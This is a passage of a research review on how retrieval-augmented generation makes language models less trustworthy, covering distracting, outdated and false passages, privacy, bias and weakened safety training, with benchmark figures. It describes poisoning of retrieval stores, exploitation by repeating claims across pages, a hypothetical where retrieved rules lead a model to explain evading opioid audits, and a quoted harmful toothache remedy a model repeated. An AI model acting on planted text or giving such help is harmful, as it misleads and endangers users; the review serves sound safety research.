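# How retrieval can make language models less trustworthy: noise, falsehood, private data, bias and weakened safety training

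## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what RLHF trains

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents related to a question and gives what it finds to a language model, which then answers. Chatbots that search the web before replying use RAG, as do office assistants that look things up in a company's manuals. Most chatbots have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that pushes a model towards answers people rate highly. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests partly through RLHF. Retrieval changes the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, and experiments are needed to find out how much of the behaviour trained by RLHF survives that change.

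### From a question to an answer

Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant that has run inside the network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since 14 September 2026. When they evaluated it, it could search 7,954 files, including the hospital's manuals, the medical fee schedule and clinical guidelines. One demonstration is a question about what to do first after a needlestick injury, in which a needle pierces the handler's skin. A useful answer depends partly on local facts, such as which department to call.

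A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents called its retrieval store. Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them before any question arrives. Enda and colleagues built a simple version to compare with their main system. Each of its passages holds 2,000 characters and overlaps the next by 200, so a sentence on the boundary usually appears whole in one of the two. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages against it and ranks them. The ten best go into the prompt with the question and an instruction. The generator, which is the language model, reads the prompt and writes the answer.

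A sparse retriever scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to words that recur in the passage and to words that are rare in the store. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and picks the passages closest to the question. For the injured nurse, a sparse retriever finds passages containing "needlestick" but may miss a page headed "accidents with sharps", which a dense retriever is more likely to find. Running both and merging the results is now standard practice, according to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026). Some systems then rank the passages again. The electrocardiography assistant in *ECG-LLM* (2025) fetches 20 passages, then uses a model that processes each passage together with the question to select the best five.

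All of these scores measure how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and wrote the probability of an answer y to a question x as

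p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k passages z that the retriever ranks highest. The factor p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator produces the answer when it reads the question with that passage. Suppose k is 2 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the generator gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 from the better passage and 0.2 from the other, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A passage with a weight of 0.3 can never contribute more than 0.3 to any answer, however misleading it is.

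Systems today mostly drop this weighting. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give the form now in general use, which in words is

answer = G(instruction + passages + question)

Here G is the generator, and the plus signs mean joining text into one prompt. Without retrieval, the same model computes G(instruction + question). The retriever's scores still determine which passages enter the prompt, but they no longer limit how much each passage influences the answer, so a passage ranked tenth can supply the whole answer.

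Another difference from the 2020 design is that developers today often add retrieved passages to the input of a finished chat model without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Lewis and colleagues used questions with known answers to train the generator and the part of the retriever that encodes questions, so the generator's weights adapted to reading retrieved text.

### Fixed pipelines and search agents

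The fixed pipeline described above searches once, usually with the question as the user typed it, and then answers. A search agent is a model that decides when to search, what to search for and what to read. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that rewrite their queries, judge the results and search again.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes retrieval as a loop. The model writes a structured request, such as the name of a search tool and some search terms. An ordinary program outside the model runs the search and appends the results to the prompt. The model then continues from the longer text, writing either another request or its answer.

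The assistant that Hokkaido's staff use works this way. It has tools for listing, searching and reading the hospital's documents, and if a search finds nothing, it tries different words or goes back to a table of contents. For the needlestick question, it might open the index of the hospital manuals, find the section on infection control and read only the page on exposure to blood.

Unlike a fixed pipeline, an agent can recover from a bad first search. Retrieved text also has more influence in an agent, because what the model reads early on affects what it searches for next. Both designs put the retrieved text in the prompt.

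### Why developers add retrieval

A language model can state many facts without consulting a document because it learned them in training and stores them in its weights, or parameters. This parametric knowledge stops at the date of the training data. For example, Lambert notes that a model without tools will struggle to say who is president today, a question that a single search can answer. Parametric knowledge is also unlikely to include a particular hospital's internal procedures. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it may still produce a fluent answer with invented content, which researchers call hallucination.

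Retrieval helps with each of these problems. An administrator can update the system by replacing a file, without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping a Wikipedia index from 2016 for one from 2018. The model also has to guess less when the right page is in the prompt. Finally, the answer can include its source. The Hokkaido assistant gives the path of each file it used, so the reader can open the file and check.

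A model still has its parametric knowledge when it is given retrieved passages. An and colleagues distinguish two common instructions, one to use only the documents and one to use them together with the model's own knowledge. Even the stricter instruction is only text in the prompt, and it doesn't stop the model from drawing on its memory. When a passage and that memory support different answers (a knowledge conflict), the model may give either one.

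Lewis and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They suggested giving a retrieval-augmented system a medical index, but also warned that outside sources will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

### What RLHF optimises

A model that has had only its main training on web text continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps, and their method is still the standard way to explain RLHF.

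RLHF begins with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes the reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then fitted a function r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, so that

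probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 2 points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Fitting consists of adjusting r until the preferences people actually expressed become as probable as possible.

In the last step the model writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Leaving out an optional term that protects general language skills, the quantity to maximise is

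E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with x drawn from D and y written by π

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model at the start of this step, D is the set of training prompts, and E is the average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training pushes hard enough for a high score, the model produces answers that score well but that no one would like.

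This objective includes nothing specific to safety. A model learns to refuse only if the people or models rating its answers prefer refusals, and InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first during training, even for requests that might do harm. Later developers added examples and ratings aimed at harmful requests. Safety training is the part of a model's later training, including RLHF, that teaches it to refuse such requests and avoid harmful or biased answers. RLHF is now one of several components of later training, and Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

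D matters most for retrieval because the objective averages the reward and the penalty only over the prompts in that set. If none of them contain retrieved text, the objective does not directly train the model how to respond to prompts that do. The reward model has the same limit, since its scores depend on the prompts people saw when they ranked answers.

Ouyang and colleagues published a breakdown of the prompts used for their reward model. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of them. Answering a question from a supplied text, the task closest to RAG, made up 2.6%, summarizing 4.2%, and extracting information 1.9%. A prompt from the simple hospital pipeline is very different from most of these, because it can contain up to 20,000 characters of manuals and guidelines around a question of perhaps one line.

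The training may still work on such prompts, because models generalise. Lambert reports that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than imitation alone, and InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages that were very rare in its training data. Developers now also train models on long sequences of searches and results, so D has changed a good deal since 2022. They usually exclude the search results from the text the model learns to predict, so it learns to use retrieved text without learning to write it. But the leading companies do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how often the prompts combine retrieved documents with a request the model should refuse. Practice at using retrieved text does not automatically include practice at refusing such requests. An and colleagues concluded from their tests that safety achieved without retrieval does not necessarily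 carry over to RAG.

Adding passages to the prompt does not change the model's weights, so it does not erase anything the model learned from RLHF. If the passages are removed, the old behaviour returns. With the passages, the model computes the same function on a different input, which may be far from anything in D.

### Five ways the hospital assistant could fail

In *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that retrieving passages, adding them to the prompt and generating the answer each bring new risks, which they group under headings such as reliability, privacy, fairness and safety. The cases below use a hospital assistant to show how these risks differ. They are invented and describe no incident at Hokkaido.

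A retriever can return an irrelevant passage. For example, when a nurse asks about a needlestick injury, it might return a page on ordering needles because the page repeats the word "needle". The page may only take up space in the prompt, but if it names the supplies office, the model may tell the nurse to call there.

A retrieved passage can be false. For example, an old edition of the manual is still in the store and gives a telephone extension that no longer works. The model can't correct a local number from its parametric knowledge. At Hokkaido, neither users nor the model can alter the hospital documents. This prevents tampering through the assistant but doesn't remove mistakes already in the files. Enda and colleagues found one such mistake in their own collection, introduced while converting a document, and later corrected it.

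A retrieved passage can contain private information. Suppose the store also holds incident reports. The best match for the nurse's question might be last month's report, which names an injured colleague and gives the patient's infection status. The report is accurate and relevant, but the nurse should not see it. Hokkaido's closed network keeps patient data inside the hospital, but preventing one employee from reading about another requires permissions on the documents themselves. The files in the evaluation were manuals, guidelines and reference material. The plan is to let the model read patient records directly, which will increase the risk.

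Retrieved passages can be slanted even when every sentence in them is true. Suppose a manager asks which safety needle the hospital should buy, and the document store contains three brochures from one manufacturer and nothing from its competitors. The recommendation would lean towards that manufacturer, and the file paths listed under the answer would make it look well supported.

Suppose someone asks how to take opioids from a hospital ward without the theft showing up in an audit, and the model refuses when it receives the question alone. With retrieval, the prompt also contains the hospital's rules for storing and counting controlled drugs, and an instruction to answer from the documents. The model might now treat the request as an ordinary question about hospital procedure and answer by working out where the checks are weakest. Cleaning up the document store would not prevent this failure,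 because the rules are accurate and staff need to be able to read them.

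## Irrelevant and distracting passages

The page on ordering needles in the hospital example could be accurate in every sentence and still send the nurse to the wrong office.

### Why a retriever returns passages without the answer

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) defines a retriever's output as the k passages most similar to the question, with no minimum similarity score. If k is five, the generator receives five passages even when the best is a poor match or the store contains no answer.

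A high retrieval score doesn't guarantee that a passage is useful. If someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, a sentence giving the birth date of Lincoln's eldest son matches the question closely but doesn't answer it.

Park, Moon and colleagues (2025) measured how often retrievers return passages that don't contain the answer. Their benchmark, *MIRAGE*, has 7,560 questions and 37,800 passages from Wikipedia. Each question comes with five passages, which the researchers found by article title, and at least one contains the answer. The best retriever they tested, NV-Embed-v2, ranked a passage with the answer first for 79% of the questions, but only 23% of all the passages in its top five contained the answer. That share is low partly because most questions have only one or two such passages. Still, even when the answer is known to be in the collection, a good retriever returns about three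 useless passages for every useful one in its top five.

The documents given to a model often lack the information needed to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. After checking that Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels agreed with human ones 93% of the time, they used it to label the documents supplied with several public benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the documents were insufficient for 55% of the sampled questions. Even in FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages, they were insufficient for about 23%.

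### How a useless passage changes the answer

Without retrieval, a model either answers from what it learned in training or declines to answer (abstains). Given documents, models abstain less. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from abstaining on 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 19%. Many of the new answers were right, which is the purpose of retrieval, but the models also gave wrong answers to questions that the documents could not settle. In a set of 115 difficult, hand-labelled questions, 52 came with insufficient documents. Gemini answered 40% of those 52 wrongly, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 15%. The set is small and the models date from 2024, but it is clear enough that a model that would have abstained, or remembered the right answer, can instead take a wrong one from the documents.

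Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a measure. They give a model a question and one passage that does not contain the answer, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect of the passage is then

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

If the model would abstain with probability 0.3, the passage scores 0.7. The score takes little compute because it requires only that probability, not a written answer. However, a model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also counts as distracted. The researchers therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question, since that tendency should affect them all about equally.

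One example is the question of which film features the song "On the Road Again", to which the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written for the experiment describes the popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and explicitly says that this is wrong. For the small model Falcon-3-3B, this passage scored 1.0, and the model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even when the correct passage was also in the prompt. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the same passage scored 0.04.

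To test whether the score predicts real errors, the researchers added either a weak distracting passage (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8) to a prompt that already contained the right passage. They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The hard passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.1% with a weak passage and to 75.2% with a hard one. Passages that were more distracting for one model were usually more distracting for the others, but the size of a given passage's effect could vary greatly between models, as the film example shows.

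### Which passages do most harm

Early studies mostly tested whether noise hurts at all. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems and found that models were easily distracted. The RGB benchmark, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, tests four abilities, including robustness to noisy documents and rejecting a question when no document answers it. *The Power of Noise* (2024) then separated random passages from related ones. Surprisingly, random passages did no harm and could even improve answers when placed in the right position, while related passages without the answer made them worse.

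More recent results only partly support the idea that random text is harmless. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, appended two or three off-topic sentences to documents that still contained the answer. This lowered scores, averaged over three versions of the test, by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 4.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five models. False answers in the documents lowered the same five models' scores by 25 to 71 points. The questions were multiple choice, and each document stated the correct option outright, so this was an easy test of ignoring irrelevant text.

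In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on problems from 11 existing benchmarks. Each problem came in four versions: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on the clean version, 81% with a random document and 33% with a hard negative. This is consistent with the 2024 result, but other models behaved differently. The open model gpt-oss-120b dropped only from 77% to 72% with hard negatives, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random documents (41%) than with hard negatives (63%).

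The paper's reported fall of up to 80% needs careful interpretation because it comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and is based on a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. That model scored 0.8% on one customer-service task with hard negatives. The ordinary average of its 11 scores falls by about 45%, still a large drop. Hard negatives written for each question are also probably more distracting than the passages a retriever finds by accident in a hospital's manuals.

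Outdated passages pose a different problem because they contain an answer that used to be right. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built a search engine that holds both the old and the new versions. They scored a correct answer as 1, an admission of uncertainty as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Adding outdated passages to current ones lowered the performance of the three models they tested by at least 20%. When the retriever found only outdated passages, the models did worse than when it found nothing relevant, because they gave confident wrong answers instead of saying they were unsure. This happened even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each document, and told the model to prefer the latest information.

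Passages that contain only part of the needed information often help. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about which role an actress from a certain film played in a television series. The documents list the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model has to supply the role from memory. Across three benchmarks, the better models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and the models already knew many others, but they could not answer some of the questions without the documents.

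No experiment has tested all four kinds of passage on the same models, so any ranking is rough. Outdated passages and on-topic passages that suggest a wrong answer appear to do the most harm. Off-topic text usually has little effect on strong models, and a passage with part of the answer helps more often than it hurts.

### Longer reasoning and noisy context

Reasoning models can be distracted by a useless passage even when they think for longer. Lee and colleagues sorted their distractors by similarity to the question and found that as similarity rose, models wrote longer chains of thought and got fewer answers right. The length of the distractor did not explain this. The models seem to spend the extra reasoning checking the distractor. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning causes the errors, since a confusing prompt could produce both.

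The researchers also gave the models a retriever and a calculator and let them plan in several steps. These agents beat the plain models on clean problems but lost to them on noisy ones. When an agent picked up a wrong idea from a distractor, it carried the idea into later steps and kept calling its tools based on it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle noise better, but a search agent reads far more retrieved text than a fixed pipeline, so it has more chances to go wrong.

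### What the MIRAGE scores measure

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) reports much larger losses. The paper is mainly about whether retrieval makes models answer harmful questions, but it includes a check on ordinary ability in which five open models answered 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE. The models scored 82 to 92% with documents containing the answer, but 20 to 33% in the "mixed" setting, which adds distractors.

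The original MIRAGE results suggest that distractors leave most of the benefit of retrieval intact. Models lost only about 4 to 9 points in the mixed setting, which consists of the five passages that belong to a question, including at least one with the answer.

| Source | Model | No documents | Answer-bearing only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 6.6% | 83.0% | 74.2% |
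| Park and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 7.4% | 90.2% | 83.7% |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4o | 45.8% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% |

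Qwen2-7B lost 6 points in the first study, while its successor Qwen-2.5-7B lost 58 in the second. This gap is more likely to come from differences between the two mixed settings than from the successor being ten times as distractible. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe their setting as distractors plus "a capped amount of answer-bearing evidence", but do not give the number of documents or the size of the cap. If the cap removed the answer from many prompts, scores would be low even without distraction. Differences in the prompt or the sample of questions might also contribute. The 20 to 33% scores are therefore poor evidence about distraction, and the original drop of 4 to 9 points is a better estimate of how much a few related passages lower scores when the answer is definitely in the prompt.

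### How many passages, and in what order

Each additional passage makes it more likely that the prompt contains the answer, but also adds material that could mislead the model. Park and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving models the top one, three or five passages from a retriever. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly both from the answer-bearing passage alone and from the retrieved passages. With NV-Embed-v2 as the retriever, GPT-4o's share rose from 75.8% with one passage to 80.4% with three and 80.5% with five. Llama-2-7B's share rose from 64.8% to 66.2%, then fell to 63.0%, so the last two passages hurt this weaker model more than they helped.

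With Contriever, the weakest of the retrievers, GPT-4o instead kept improving as it received more passages, from 55.4% to 65.2% to 68.5%, because the right passage was often in fourth or fifth place. The best number of passages therefore depends on how well the retriever ranks them and how well the generator ignores what it doesn't need.

The position of a passage in the prompt also matters, although the evidence is older. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues found that models made best use of information near the beginning or end of a long prompt and often missed it in the middle. To account for this, Amiraz and colleagues ran every pair of passages in both orders and averaged the results, so their figures don't measure the effect. Models have since become very good at finding one fact hidden in a long unrelated text, and Lee and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5 could do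 this almost perfectly. But unrelated text doesn't compete with the answer, so success at this task doesn't show how much order matters when a distracting passage is next to the right one.

### What the remedies cost

*Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) describes a common early remedy, which is to rerank the retrieved passages and keep only the top few. Better ranking does help. In MIRAGE, GPT-4o scored 20 points higher on a single passage from the best retriever than on one from the worst. But keeping fewer passages can also remove the answer. With NV-Embed-v2, going from five passages to one removed four possible distractions but lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 5 points, because the first passage lacked the answer for about a fifth of the questions.

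Reranking can also move the more distracting irrelevant passages toward the top. Amiraz and colleagues had a reranker reorder the top 20 passages and found that the irrelevant ones among the first five were, on average, more distracting than those in the same positions without reranking. Both the retriever and the reranker have ranked such a passage highly, so it may well mislead the language model too. The researchers did not measure whether this outweighs the benefit of moving the right passage up, but the MIRAGE figures suggest that it usually doesn't.

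Another remedy is to train the generator on distracting passages. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. For half the questions, one passage contained the answer and the other four were as distracting as possible. For the rest, all five were distracting. On new questions from the same collection, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% when the prompt lacked the answer. Training on ordinary reranked passages raised it to only 19.9%. When the prompt contained the answer, the model trained on distracting passages scored 59.8%, 3 points below the one trained on ordinary passages but above the 56.7% of the model without fine-tuning. On another collection, PopQA, the loss was 4 points.

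The loss is small compared with the gain, but the gain came from the model learning to fall back on memory, because training rewarded it for giving the correct answer even when no passage supported it. The model did not learn to abstain, and most of its answers to questions without a supporting passage were still wrong.

Lee and colleagues tried several kinds of training on noisy prompts. Fine-tuning on example answers usually lowered scores. With random documents, Qwen3-4B dropped from 74% to 56% on MultihopRAG. Reinforcement learning worked better, especially with an added reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt while reasoning. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that found the right passage. With hard negatives, the combined reward raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 61% to 65% on MultihopRAG and from 47% to 52%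 on Musique. But Qwen3-4B lost about 3 points on one question set with random documents, and for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, rewarding only the final answer worked better on all three retrieval benchmarks with hard negatives.

The last option is to abstain when the documents are insufficient, but always doing so would lose many correct answers. In the Musique sample, 55% of questions had insufficient documents, and GPT-4o answered 61% of those correctly. Refusing them all would lose about 34 correct answers per 100 questions and prevent at most 21 wrong ones.

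Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were wrong. The operator chooses how many questions to leave unanswered. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines 30 of them and gets 54 of the other 70 right, it loses 6 correct answers and avoids 24 errors. Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised accuracy among the answered questions by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one benchmark, with about 70% of questions answered. It did not improve accuracy for the smaller Gemma 2 27B on Musique.

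Training the model itself to abstain produced poor results. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 3 on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. On Musique, its correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23%, its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%, and its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2% or fewer. The experiment used one small model, and the researchers report that the training was unstable, so it is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. But it suggests that a few hundred examples of abstaining are not enough.

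Even a perfect test of sufficiency would accept outdated passages, because the definition requires only that a passage support a plausible answer, which need not be true. For example, a page that names the previous president supports a plausible answer to "Who is president?"

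## False passages and the model's own knowledge

The damage from a false passage depends on whether the model would have answered correctly without it and on how readily the model changes its answer to match the passage. For example, an outdated page that names the previous president does harm only if the model would otherwise have named the current one.

### When following the passage pays

For a question with one right answer, there are four cases.

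| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on its own | Right answer | Right only if the model ignores the passage |
| Model wrong on its own | Right only if the model follows the passage | Wrong answer |

Let m be the share of questions the model answers correctly without the passage, and p the share for which the passage gives the right answer. Context reliance, c, is how often the model follows the passage when it conflicts with the model's own answer. Assume for now that c is the same whether the passage is right or wrong.

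Let b be the share of questions on which both are right. The model alone is then right on m − b of the questions, and the passage alone on p − b. The system gets all of b, keeps a fraction 1 − c of the questions only the model knew, and gains a fraction c of those only the passage had right:

accuracy = b + (1 − c)(m − b) + c(p − b) = m + c(p − m)

The b terms cancel, so it makes no difference whether the model and the passages tend to be wrong about the same questions.

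If a model is right 70% of the time on its own and always follows the passage, then m = 0.7 and c = 1. When 90% of the passages are right, its accuracy rises to 0.7 + (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.9. When only half are right, it falls to 0.7 + (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.5. A model that follows the passage in half of all conflicts (c = 0.5) would have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 in these two cases. Always following the passage improves accuracy only when the passages are right more often than the model.

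The result of that comparison can vary with the kind of question. A model knows almost none of a hospital's telephone extensions, so even a badly kept manual improves its answers. It already knows the capital of France, so a passage can hardly improve that answer but can still make it wrong. Even a store with a high average p can contain a planted page, and p may be zero for the question that page addresses.

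A good system would follow true passages more often than false ones. If c₁ is its reliance on right passages and c₂ its reliance on wrong ones, the formula becomes

accuracy = m + c₁(p − b) − c₂(m − b)

Suppose again that m = 0.7 and p = 0.5, with unrelated errors, so b = 0.35. A model that follows 90% of the right passages and 30% of the wrong ones scores 0.7 + 0.135 − 0.105 = 0.73. That is slightly better than the model alone, even though half the passages are wrong. Most of the remedies below try to raise c₁ without raising c₂. Neither formula covers cases where the model declines to answer or where several passages disagree.

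### What makes a model follow a passage

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reviews early experiments on how much models rely on context, which gave conflicting results. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to rely on their own knowledge, particularly when the names were familiar. In 2023 Xie and colleagues found that models often changed their answers when the evidence was convincing.

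Differences in the passages may explain part of this. Longpre's group made false passages by swapping one name for another, which can leave the rest of the text inconsistent with the new name. A passage written from scratch around a false answer can be detailed and consistent. Models also tend to favour facts that are common knowledge, so a false passage about an obscure official should mislead them more often than one about a famous president.

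Kortukov and colleagues found in 2024 that models accept corrections from realistic documents more reliably than the artificial tests had suggested. But a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the text. A page about a new president that also mentions the predecessor might therefore fail to correct the model.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the task affects how much a model relies on the passage it is given. They took questions with two or more supported answers from published datasets. They asked each model the same question in several wordings and kept the question only if the model always chose the same answer and rejected the alternative. The model then received one of three passages: one that supported its answer, a real passage that supported the other answer, or a passage that another model had rewritten to be implausible. One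 question is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact caused them, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars did, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

In one task, GPT-5.2 was instructed to answer from memory and treat the passage as a distraction. It gave its own earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The plausible passages came from real sources and their answers were also acceptable, so these figures measure how much the model relied on the passage rather than how readily it accepted falsehoods. Still, the model dropped its earlier answer in most cases of plausible contradiction, despite the instruction to answer from memory.

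In another task, models were told to use only the passage, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it matched the model's memory. Its memory affected its answers despite the instruction. Making the wording stronger or weaker changed the scores, but models still did best when the passage matched their memory. Conflict hardly mattered when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. The prompt "use only the documents" therefore changes c but doesn't fix it at 1, and "use your own knowledge" doesn't bring it to 0.

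The researchers also added to the plausible passages an explanation of why they contradicted the model's belief. This made the model rely more on the passage, which helped when it was supposed to answer from the passage and hurt when it was supposed to answer from memory. Repeating the passage to reach the same length helped at least as much in the passage-only task and did less harm in the memory task. The remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt. Repetition adds no evidence, so anyone who can publish the same claim on many pages could exploit this weakness.

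A model that relies heavily on its context can give dangerous answers as well as inaccurate ones. One passage in the study advises people with toothache to polish away the decay with sandpaper and apply a few drops of motor oil. A model repeated all of this advice when asked whether toothache can be treated at home. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful, although the answer was correct under the test's rules because it matched the reference answer, "Yes".

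This matters for research on false passages because many experiments use a language model to grade the answers. On 50 examples, chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders, and 0.90 between the human graders themselves. If a grading model gives lower scores to answers that faithfully repeat a falsehood from a passage, the models being tested will appear to rely on their passages less than they do.

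### Trusting the passage, trusting memory or declining

*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built around the four cases and assigns a correct response to each. If the passage and the model's knowledge are both right, the system should use both. If only one is right, it should follow that one. If both are wrong, it should decline to answer. The dataset has 36,266 multiple-choice questions, each with "I don't know" among the options.

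To make models comparable, the researchers supplied the "memory" as text. For questions about long-established facts, GPT-4-turbo wrote a correct statement to serve as the memory, and the passage was either genuine or had a false name in place of the true one. For facts that changed or first appeared after February 2023, the memory was outdated or empty, and the passage was again either correct or altered. For example, a model asked about the iPhone 16's processor should answer if the passage gives the correct name, A18, and respond "I don't know" if the name has been changed to A17.

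The models rarely declined to answer. Declining was the right response to about 30% of the questions, but with ordinary retrieval GPT-3.5-turbo declined on 5.8% of all questions, Qwen 72B on 9.5% and Llama-3-8B on 1.8%. These are old models, but Joren and colleagues found the same pattern when documents were insufficient.

The researchers also ran published methods on two other collections. RealtimeQA pairs correct evidence with news questions from after the models' training. A poisoned version of HotpotQA has corrupted evidence but correct memory text. The scores below are for GPT-3.5-turbo.

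| Method | Correct passages (RealtimeQA) | Poisoned passages (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.5% | 44.4% |
| Prompt that favours the passage (OPIN) | 76.3% | 23.5% |
| Method that favours the model's own consistent answers (USC) | 26.3% | 70.7% |
| BRIDGE, the researchers' own system | 78.5% | 72.2% |

OPIN and USC behave as the formula predicts. Making the model rely more on the context gains 4 points when the passages are good and loses 21 when they are poisoned. Making it rely less helps with poisoned passages but hurts with good ones, with a very large loss on recent news. Neither setting suits a store that contains both good and poisoned passages.

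For each question, a trained component in BRIDGE first estimates how much to rely on retrieval and how much on the model's memory, for example 80% and 20%. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and divides them between the retriever and the model in roughly those proportions. It then compares the resulting texts with each other and with the original evidence. Depending on how well they match, a decision tree determines whether the model uses everything, only its own knowledge or only the documents, or declines to answer. Retrieved evidence has to pass a higher threshold than the model's knowledge. In unclear cases the system tries again, and after three failed attempts it declines. Each question takes an average of about six language model calls.

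With Qwen 72B, BRIDGE answered 99.8% of questions correctly when only the memory text was right and 90.9% when only the passage was. When both were wrong, it correctly declined to answer 61.6% of questions. Without the decision tree, it correctly declined 19.3%.

These results probably overstate how well BRIDGE recognises false passages. In the training data, every question labelled "depend on memory" concerns old facts, and every question labelled "depend on retrieval" concerns recent ones. The system can therefore do well by judging whether a question is about something recent, without detecting that a passage is false. Relying on memory for old facts and retrieval for recent ones is a useful rule, since a model's memory is usually better for old facts. But BRIDGE did worst on false passages about recent events, where this rule gives little protection because the model has nothing to check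 the passage against.

### Planted passages

Some false passages are in the store because an attacker put them there, which researchers call poisoning. The attacker only needs a way to add text to something the system searches, such as a shared company folder or the open web. They don't need access to the model or the user's prompt.

To change an answer, a planted text has to be retrieved for the question, and the generator then has to believe it:

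P(attack succeeds) = P(retrieved) × P(model gives the false answer | retrieved)

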